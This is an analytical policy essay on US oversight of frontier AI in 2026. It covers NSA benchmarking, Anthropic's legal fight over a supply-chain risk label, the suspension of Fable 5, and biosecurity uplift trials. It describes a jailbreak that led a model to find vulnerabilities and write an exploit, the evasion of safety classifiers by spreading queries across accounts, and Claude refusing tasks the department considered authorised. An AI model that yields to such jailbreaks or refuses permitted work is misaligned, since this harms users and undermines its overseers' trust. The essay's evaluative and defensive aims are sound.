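The NSA Director sets the standard for covered models and decides whether a model meets it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that no outside expert can catch the agency's mistakes. A flawed benchmark could miss a dangerous model or subject a harmless one to a month of review, and the developer might never see enough of the tests to explain what had gone wrong.

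Liu proposes that the Defence Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. This largely meets the objection that outsiders can't check the benchmark without learning secrets that would help foreign hackers, because these centres already do classified work for the agencies in secure buildings. Their contracts also restrict what they can do for other clients, so they don't depend on money from the developers. Government officials would still make the final decision. Liu admits that another assessor would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the contracts already exist.

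The centres would be less independent of the government than of the companies, because the Defence Department, which includes the NSA, pays for much of their work. A centre might be reluctant to tell such an important client that its benchmark was bad. Even so, a review by a centre would be more likely to catch a technical error than no review.

Liu also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. These companies would get a powerful tool before their competitors, and a bank that was left out might reasonably want to know why. NIST could say what kinds of organisation qualify without naming the ones chosen or revealing anything about the tests.

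### Models and companies left out

The Congressional Research Service warned about narrow criteria a month before the framework was finished, and the exclusion of open models lends that warning some support. Anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it afterwards. The last chance to prevent harm therefore comes before release, which makes an early test more valuable for an open model than for a closed one.

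Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. Chinese companies have no reason to hand models to the NSA, and officials can use procurement rules or trade restrictions against them instead. This is a fair argument for exempting Chinese models, but it doesn't explain why American open models should be exempt. The administration wants the world to adopt these American models. Cairncross was promoting them at a security conference on the day developers learned of the exemption, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Officials may have feared that even a voluntary review would discourage companies from publishing their weights.

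Smaller developers are not sure whether the exemption helps them. Some people told Nolan that it would let companies trying to catch up avoid a regulatory burden. Others worried that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to be "government-approved". Developers of open models didn't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. The government has good reason to concentrate on the most capable models, since it has few testers and weak models pose little danger, but it can do so without keeping the procedure from everyone else. A small company that doesn't know the rules can't prepare for a review or tell its customers why it hasn't had one.

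### Secrecy and speed

A White House official defended the decision not to publish by saying that even if something is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", Axios reported. A stronger argument for secrecy is that publishing a benchmark would show foreign governments which hacking skills the NSA fears most, and a developer could train its model to do badly on the tests. Developers may also speak more openly about a model's weaknesses if they know competitors won't hear about them.

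These reasons apply to the tests and their results, but they are much less persuasive for the rules, such as how a developer applies, who may see its model, and what happens if the two sides disagree. Trump classified the benchmarking process but not the framework. According to Forlini, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules".

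People who want different policies share this objection. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, fears that officials will control too much, and told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Representative Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring a bill to put civilians in charge of oversight, fears that nobody will be able to hold officials to account, and said oversight belonged in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Neither can tell from the published order how much control officials have.

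David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued that cutting the review from 90 days to 30 let developers take part without delaying their releases, Breaking Defense reported. In a voluntary scheme, a developer that expects to lose three months to a competitor will probably stay out, and the government will then learn nothing about its model before release. With only 30 days, however, testers may run out of time. A month is probably enough for a fixed set of tests, but the most serious discoveries can come from following up something that at first looks harmless, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent. The agencies could continue testing after release, as the CAISI agreements allow, although some customers would already have the model by then.

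## Anthropic's dispute with the US government in 2026

In 2026 the US government was Anthropic's customer and testing partner, but it also twice used legal powers against the company. In March the Defence Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after they failed to agree on how the military could use the company's Claude models. In June the Commerce Department restricted access to two new Anthropic models, and the company had to switch them off. Work on security continued throughout, so the case gives some idea of how free a developer is to refuse the government.

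### The quarrel over military use

Anthropic's relationship with the US government began well. Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Claude was also the first commercial language model officials cleared for classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*.

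The two sides then fell out over the terms of use. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Reports that the military had already used Claude in combat operations made the talks harder. One of these reports, which Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* attributes to Al Jazeera, was about the January operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

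An Anthropic executive raised concerns about the use of Claude in an overseas mission. According to a court opinion quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*, this alarmed the department and the contractor that supplied it with Claude, and both began to doubt whether Anthropic would keep the software working when soldiers depended on it.

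In February Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth asked Anthropic to drop its limits, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation on 27 February and issued the formal determination on 3 March. The war with Iran began within days of the dispute, and the military still used Claude in it, according to a CNBC story retold in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

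### What the designation does

The government normally uses this label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Hegseth applied it to Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

| Law | Court | Ruling | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on defence procurement | Federal district court in San Francisco | Unlawful (27 August) | A permanent injunction blocks this designation |
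| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) | In force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

Anthropic lost its military contracts because of the designation, which also affects its other customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that contractors with the standard FASCSA clauses may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report it, and stop if the department tells them to. A company that builds radars, for example, might have to check whether its programmers used Claude on the radar software, but it could probably still use Claude on a civilian product. The firm says it will depend on the case whether the duties cover office functions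 outside the government work. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but no court has assessed that figure.

The San Francisco injunction does not lift the ban under FASCSA, though some news reports said the ban remained lifted. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the designation as an active requirement, because the injunction covers only the other law.

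### Why the courts disagreed

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the department had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. She wrote that officials wanted to make a public example of the company for its "arrogance" and had no articulable reason to believe it would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

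The case in Washington depended partly on the meaning of the word "manipulate". FASCSA covers the risk that someone "may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must mean a hostile act because it follows a list of hostile acts, and Hegseth had not found that the company acted with malice. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the law doesn't require malice. He wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to do work the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

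The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter ClaudeGov, the government version of Claude, once it was in service. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The majority also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since fixed those problems. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk Congress had in mind.

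The majority's reading is very broad, because nearly every software supplier can update its product and so could "manipulate" it in this sense. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would become a supply chain risk by refusing to send its staff into a war zone without protection.

The courts also disagreed about Hegseth's motive. The appeals judges accepted that Anthropic's public statements were protected speech and that the designation harmed the company, but saw "no causal connection" between the statements and the designation. In their view, Hegseth acted because the contract talks had failed. That motive is hard to separate from retaliation, because the company's public criticism was about the same talks.

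The order of events counts against the department. Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines, a former Director of National Intelligence, told the court in October that an agency must identify a threat, consider alternatives and document its reasons before it acts. Hegseth had announced his decision four days before the formal determination, a sequence the former officials called "the hallmark of pretext", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The majority excused the short procedure because of the war's urgency. But if the department feared that Anthropic would disable Claude in battle, it took a serious risk by continuing to use it there. It may have had no replacement ready, and that dependence would itself be a reason to worry about a supplier that sets conditions.

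Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The administration opposed the petition on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026)). Full courts rarely agree to rehear a case, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full D.C. Circuit had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

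### Mythos at the NSA

While the department was defending the ban in court, one of its agencies, the NSA, was using Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model, as Breaking Defense reported in June. In May Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, had called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it was good at finding and repairing software flaws, and said the whole government was handling the matter.

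On 20 November, Michael repeated that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it was not using it for war activities, its supply chain or the things Anthropic refuses to do. His answer did not rule out the use of Claude in the NSA's work.

The department could reasonably treat the two uses differently. An analyst searching software for flaws can switch tools if the supplier withdraws, but a commander in the middle of an operation may not be able to. Anthropic's two disputed limits also have little to do with finding flaws. However, it would be odd for an intelligence agency's cyber work to rely on a supplier that officials suspect of tampering with its product. The NSA's use of Mythos therefore suggests that the department worries more about Anthropic's conditions than about sabotage.

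Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was a risk because its terms of service ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two Anthropic has defended in public, and he didn't say which terms he meant.

### New terms for suppliers

Trump's memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, turned the department's complaint into a general policy. Besides offering security partnerships, it sets conditions for companies that supply AI to military and intelligence agencies. A supplier may not disable a system or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must end their contracts with a company that repeatedly acts against the policy, though they can waive this requirement for up to a year at a time.

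The rule on changes helps a military unit know that it is running the version it tested, which matters because an update can change a model's behaviour. It also prevents a supplier from using an update to settle an argument about policy. However, the rule could delay an urgent repair. A developer that learns users can trick a model into giving dangerous help may want to retrain a filter within hours, and a stricter filter can change what the model will do for everyone. If officials regard that as a material change, the developer has to wait for their approval.

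An agency can end a contract "for default", which treats the supplier as having broken its obligations, or "for convenience", which requires no fault. A single disagreement would probably not count as a repeated pattern, although the memorandum leaves that judgment to agencies.

The waiver provision would let an agency keep a product it needs from a supplier that has broken the rules. Breaking Defense linked the provision to the NSA's use of Mythos, but the memorandum names no company, and the terms and expiry date of any waiver for Mythos do not appear to be public. A one-year limit gives the agency time to find a replacement, but it also requires the supplier to win approval again each year.

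Experts whom Breaking Defense interviewed had little doubt that these clauses came from the Anthropic dispute. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said there was "no other interpretation". He thought that if the administration lost in court, it could use the memorandum to cancel the company's contracts again. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, considered that unlikely and saw a broader aim of reducing dependence on single suppliers. She added that officials would have to write the policy into contracts one by one, and she was waiting to see how they would word the clauses.

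Trump also gave Hegseth 90 days to submit a new version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. This matters to the original dispute because a company that accepts "all lawful purposes" relies on the government's rules to prevent uses the company objects to, and the government can rewrite some of those rules without asking it.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June, four days after the memorandum, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyber defence programme.

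Fable 5 relied partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Anthropic had set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless. This safety margin annoyed legitimate users, but it meant that someone who got slightly past the classifiers would usually reach only harmless material. A jailbreak is a trick that gets past a model's safeguards. The most serious kind, a universal jailbreak, opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities, and nobody had found one for Fable 5.

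Researchers at Amazon found a narrower method that got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

According to The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a second-hand summary of press reporting, officials heard about the report, had the NSA look at Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". They urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei asked for more time and information but made no commitment, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". If this account is right, officials asked for cooperation first and imposed the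 export controls within about a day of not getting it.

The Commerce Department sent the order in a private letter, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June. Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the department used its power over exports to require Anthropic to get permission before any foreign national used either model. The rule also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Congressional Research Service was therefore right in substance that the administration required the suspension, although the letter restricted only foreign nationals' access.

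Export controls are an awkward way to restrict access to a hosted model. Officials use them mainly to keep goods, software and technical knowledge from reaching other countries, but a hosted model's customers receive its answers, not its weights. Ghaffary and Eastland called the order the most significant federal intervention so far in an AI company's operations, and noted doubts about whether export law covers access to a model at all. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the question was still unresolved when the controls ended.

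More than 100 security researchers objected that the ban was also hampering defenders' legitimate work, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" on 26 June. He withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July.

The department restored access with conditions. In a letter seen by Reuters and summarised by DW, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He said the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company did not keep its commitments.

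### How dangerous was the flaw?

Anthropic tested older and weaker models on the same task and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the one exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. On this evidence, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get easily.

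Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but raises more false alarms in ordinary programming. It also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The finding would be awkward for the administration, since the old safeguards had prompted the ban. But it comes from Anthropic, and the government has not published its own evidence.

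The officials had some reason for caution. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model behind stronger safeguards. A small gap in those safeguards could matter more than its first use suggests. CAISI at first thought the flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent were harmless, but changed its view after combining them with another attack. A few days of urgent testing would have been a reasonable response. The case for keeping hundreds of millions of people from using the model for more than two weeks is considerably weaker, particularly if much less capable models could do the same thing.

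The dispute was partly due to the lack of an agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack needs, and how easily others can find the technique. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score very low on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that would have kept its product on sale, but an agreed scale would still give the company and the government more definite criteria to debate.

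### Consent and candour

The government's case is strongest when it acts as a customer. A military doesn't have to accept a software supplier's views on how to fight, and it can buy from another supplier. The government also had reason to use an existing power when it believed that a dangerous tool was exposed and that the developer would not withdraw it. With the FASCSA designation, however, the Pentagon not only refused to buy Claude but also told other companies not to use it in their work for the department.

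It is hard to tell how much of Anthropic's later cooperation was voluntary. On the day the controls ended, the company promised expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, staff to work alongside government testers, and a large allocation of computing power for government research. Much of this extended nearly two years of earlier testing, and Anthropic had spent ten weeks helping officials develop the approach behind Executive Order 14409, so it might have made the same promises without the ban. But some of them overlap with the conditions in Lutnick's letter, and a company that shares its findings under threat of losing its product is not free to stop when it likes. The executive order's ban on mandatory preclearance did not protect Anthropic from this pressure, because the Commerce Department used a different power.

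The effect on candour may matter more than the terms. An executive's question about a military mission later helped the government in court. Amazon's researchers found a weakness in Fable 5, and their report led to a ban on one of the most prominent products of a company Amazon works with. Employees at other developers could conclude that it is safer not to ask questions or write things down. The former officials similarly warned that developers will hesitate to build limits into their models if any limit the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

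There is no clear sign yet that companies are reporting fewer flaws. Anthropic opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks in Fable 5, and Amazon joined the work on the severity scale. But a decline would be hard to detect, because withheld warnings leave no public trace. Anthropic says it supports a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts. Such a law would give officials a stronger power than the one they used in June, but companies would know in advance what reporting a flaw could lead to.

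## Testing models for biological misuse

To test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, a developer has to know which answers would really help. This is hard to judge because some wrong answers sound expert and some alarming ones only repeat what is in textbooks. The few people who can reliably tell the difference often can't share what they know, because much of it is classified.

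A company could hire some of these people to write down the important questions and their correct answers, but that document would be dangerous, and a thief might want it as much as the model's weights. Government laboratories already have staff with security clearances and secure buildings for such material, but they need a way to help a company without telling it the secrets.

### The nuclear precedent

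Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) found one way to do this for nuclear weapons. They began working together in April 2024, and the agency's staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported on the tests that November, but neither side disclosed the results. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that, with help from the Energy Department's national laboratories, the two had also built a classifier that sorts nuclear-related conversations into harmless and concerning ones.

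The NNSA's staff used what they learned from red-teaming to draw up a list of indicators that a conversation is about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear power, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it with Anthropic. A company can learn what to look for from such a list without being told how a weapon works.

Secrecy also complicated testing the classifier, because the NNSA couldn't show Anthropic its classified material and Anthropic didn't want to share its customers' conversations. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from the agency and generated more artificially, for a total of over 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, whose staff checked each label. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and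 repeated the process.

In this test the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons questions, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. Together, these figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were weapons questions. If there were 300 prompts, the classifier missed about 11 of some 220 weapons questions and got all 80 or so harmless ones right. That is a good result, but a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4 per cent could still get 80 harmless prompts right by luck. The test mainly shows that the classifier had learned the distinction the agency wanted, and people who disguised their questions might evade it more often.

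Real conversations did prove harder to classify. Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, where it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic gave no error rates for real traffic, so outsiders can't tell how often the classifier flags harmless conversations or catches harmful ones.

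Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, called the project security theatre. She argued that a language model is only as good as its training data, and that if Claude never saw any nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to stop. This is a strong objection if the aim is to prevent a leak of secrets. But a model can also save someone time by explaining and combining public material, and a flagged conversation may reveal that someone is trying to use it this way. The NNSA presumably tested whether Claude could do enough of this to matter, but the results are not public.

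Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could copy it. The Forum has a group working on nuclear risks, but according to the Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, it publishes material only after expert review, because even discussing the danger could spread harmful information or draw attention to it. That caution is reasonable, but it makes it hard to tell whether any other company has built a similar classifier.

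### Why biology is harder

Governments can limit nuclear weapons by guarding the fissile material they need, but biology has no real equivalent. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that biological threats start from things that are abundant in nature, and that people can work on them with common laboratory equipment. Skill is one of the main remaining barriers, and a chatbot might teach it.

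Dangerous questions are also much harder to separate from ordinary ones in biology than in nuclear physics. Most people can study nuclear physics without asking how to build a bomb, but virologists routinely ask how viruses infect people because they need to know this to develop vaccines and treatments. A student, a drug company and an attacker might all ask the same question about a failed experiment. Much of the relevant science is also published in journals, so testers can't rely on whether information is classified to decide whether it is dangerous.

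Five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 show that a developer may not be able to tell why someone is asking about biology, even when it can read the whole conversation. The cases involved biological work with possible weapons applications. In one, a researcher was using Claude to study how H5N1 bird flu adapts to mammals. Scientists study the same subject to prepare for a pandemic. Anthropic banned the accounts but did not claim that the users intended harm, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

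OpenAI tries to get around this by looking for long patterns of suspicious use and concentrating on the steps where a model's help would be most dangerous, rather than trying to block every worrying question. It took this approach after concluding, with biologists and security experts, that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of contact with an AI system, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. It also grades content with a traffic-light system, in which direct requests for help with a biological weapon are red. This should keep many honest scientists from being blocked, but a patient attacker could spread questions across several accounts or companies' models to avoid detection.

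Steph Guerra, who built up the government's capacity to test models at NIST, described three kinds of risk in a podcast from RAND (2026). A model might help someone acquire a known weapon, get past controls on dangerous materials, or design a weapon that does not exist in nature. Most published tests deal with the first. Controls on materials depend heavily on the companies that make DNA to order.

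### Uplift and how to measure it

Testers try to measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have. If 10 out of 100 beginners can complete a laboratory task with only the internet, and 15 out of 100 can complete it with the internet and a chatbot, the chatbot has raised the success rate by a factor of 1.5. Even an impressive answer from a chatbot provides no uplift beyond the time it saves if the same answer is on the first page of a web search.

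The cheapest tests compare a model's score on expert questions with the scores of human specialists, rather than measuring uplift directly. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, has 322 questions, many about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. It includes pictures and is meant to cover the practical knowledge that people usually pick up in the lab. SecureBio also has a test of very rare expert knowledge. When SecureBio examined an OpenAI model before release, one version scored higher on that test than any other company's model, but no higher than OpenAI's previous best.

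A developer can quickly run such tests on every new model, but the scores need careful interpretation. A model may refuse some questions, and a score based only on those it answered may not reflect its full ability. The human specialists often answer only part of the test. Most importantly, the person who writes an exam question already knows which details matter, while a beginner in a laboratory may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer.

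Tests of protocols and troubleshooting come closer to real work. In a protocol test, the model writes instructions for an experiment and specialists judge whether they would work. In a troubleshooting test, it explains why an experiment failed. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, models outperformed PhD-level experts on both, and on open-ended questions. They still had trouble designing plasmids (small circles of DNA that biologists use as tools) from start to finish. The institute cautioned that results from controlled tests might not carry over to real work.

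UK AISI also tested how much models helped non-experts. With a model, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a difficult virology task as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. This is uplift in the strict sense, because the institute compared people with and without a model. However, the result concerns only writing a protocol, which a person would still have to carry out.

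CAISI has published much less about biology. Its early reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 covered biological abilities among other subjects. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names CAISI as one of the company's biosecurity partners but gives no test results. If officials have indeed told CAISI to stop publishing, outsiders may not learn much more.

### OpenAI and Los Alamos

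Researchers have to test people in a laboratory to find out whether a model improves their practical skills. OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which belongs to the US Energy Department, announced a study of this kind in July 2024. OpenAI (2024) explained that its earlier tests had used written tasks, and that describing a laboratory technique is much easier than performing it on real samples. The two organisations planned to test experts and beginners with GPT-4o, which can process camera images and respond by voice.

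OpenAI supplied the models and explained how they worked. Los Alamos National Laboratory designed the experiment and paid for it from its own research budget, according to the laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025). That makes the study more independent than one a developer commissions, although the laboratory still relied on OpenAI for access.

The published study was smaller than the plan. Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups of five. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use OpenAI's o1. Their harmless task, which took about three days, was to make a common bacterium produce a precursor of insulin. Participants in early trials had used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, but they found it distracting, and its instructions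 repeatedly included pressing a red button that the machines did not have, so the researchers switched to text.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished the task, compared with one of the five without it. With so few participants, even a difference this large could be due to chance. If o1 made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, at least three of those four would be in the o1 group about a quarter of the time. Experts also offered help to participants who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The researchers said the result was consistent with uplift but did not prove it.

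They also doubted that studies like this should aim for statistical significance. They argued that people differ so much in ability and motivation that it is more useful to watch how each person uses the model and where they fail. That could help a developer decide where to add a safeguard. But to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, a developer also needs to know how big the effect is, and ten people are too few to measure that reliably.

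### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best published evidence on that point. It reports a randomised trial that the team ran from June to August 2025 for Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. After everyone received four hours of training in using AI models, the researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models' safety classifiers were off.

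Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which supplies to use. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

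The main test was whether a participant could complete all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the harmless virus. Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2 per cent) did so, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant.

The people with models did better than the internet group on four of the five tasks. The biggest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. That difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance, but met it when the researchers counted only the people who attended nearly all the sessions. The model group also finished this task about six days sooner on average. The researchers divided the four tasks after the introductory one into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the model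 group than of the internet group reached each step except one.

Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a modest handicap, no effect, or more than a doubling of success. The researchers put the probability of at least some benefit at about 86 per cent. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished the core tasks, so it is weaker evidence than the main test.

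The trial was too small to rule out an important effect. The researchers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish, but far fewer did. With so few successes, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing. The trial is therefore better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

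The participants' experience helps explain the result. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and supplies for the next task. Participants with models ordered materials sooner than the internet group but chose the right ones about as often. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because physical techniques are easier to learn by watching. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to think less of the models' help, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

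The Frontier Model Forum, which the developers set up, helped fund the study. Hong and colleagues report that the funders had no authority over the design, but the Forum had one representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The researchers had registered their main test in advance, which would have made it hard to change the question to get a more convenient answer.

### What the trial leaves open

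The trial doesn't show what models released in 2026 could do for a beginner. For most of the trial, participants used models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 became available to them only about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. A newer model that got the DNA sequences right might remove one of the main obstacles, or people might still fail at the next step. Hong and colleagues also mention newer tools built for biology and warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

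It also provides little evidence about people with some training. An experienced scientist can spot a bad answer and ask a better question, so a model might help such a person more than it helps a beginner. However, the participants had an easier job than a real attacker, because someone else had set up the laboratory and bought the supplies, and they did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project.

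UK AISI's findings sound more worrying, but they don't necessarily conflict with this trial's results. A model could make beginners five times as likely to write a workable plan and still make little difference to whether they can carry it out. Transformer also quotes the institute's finding that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help. That alone isn't evidence of uplift, since some novices might also succeed without a model. In the Active Site trial, growing cells was supposed to be difficult to learn without a teacher, but more than half of the participants with only the internet learned it.

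Better laboratory trials would help, but they are slow. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and by the time its results came out in February 2026, the developers had released newer models. The Los Alamos study took even longer. A developer that waited for such a trial before every release would rarely release anything. Developers therefore usually have to base release decisions on faster tests, and use the laboratory trials to judge how informative those tests are.

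### Testing the safeguards

Testers also attack a model's safeguards, because a dangerous ability matters less if customers can't reach it. In May 2025, UK AISI began red-teaming the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI describes this as a continuing collaboration rather than a test for one product launch. Continued testing is useful because a developer can change a filter many times after release, and each change can open a new gap. UK AISI says it aims to help governments understand the risks and help leading developers make their systems more secure.

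Broadly, the testers found ways around the safeguards, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them. CyberScoop likewise reported that OpenAI and the institute worked from May to August to test and improve the safeguards. The details should stay private while they could still be misused. But without those details, an outsider can't tell whether a later model resists attack better or the testers had less time to look for weaknesses.

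Testing a model's safeguards also requires different skills from testing what it knows. SecureBio's review of the OpenAI model focused on its biological knowledge and did not systematically test how robust its safeguards were. A favourable report from a biology specialist therefore does not necessarily mean that the safeguards work well.

### From test results to decisions

Developers use these results to judge whether a model has reached a threshold, set in advance, that requires stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021. This is a stricter comparison than the one in the Active Site trial, because the trial's internet group could use everything on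 the web in 2025 except AI.

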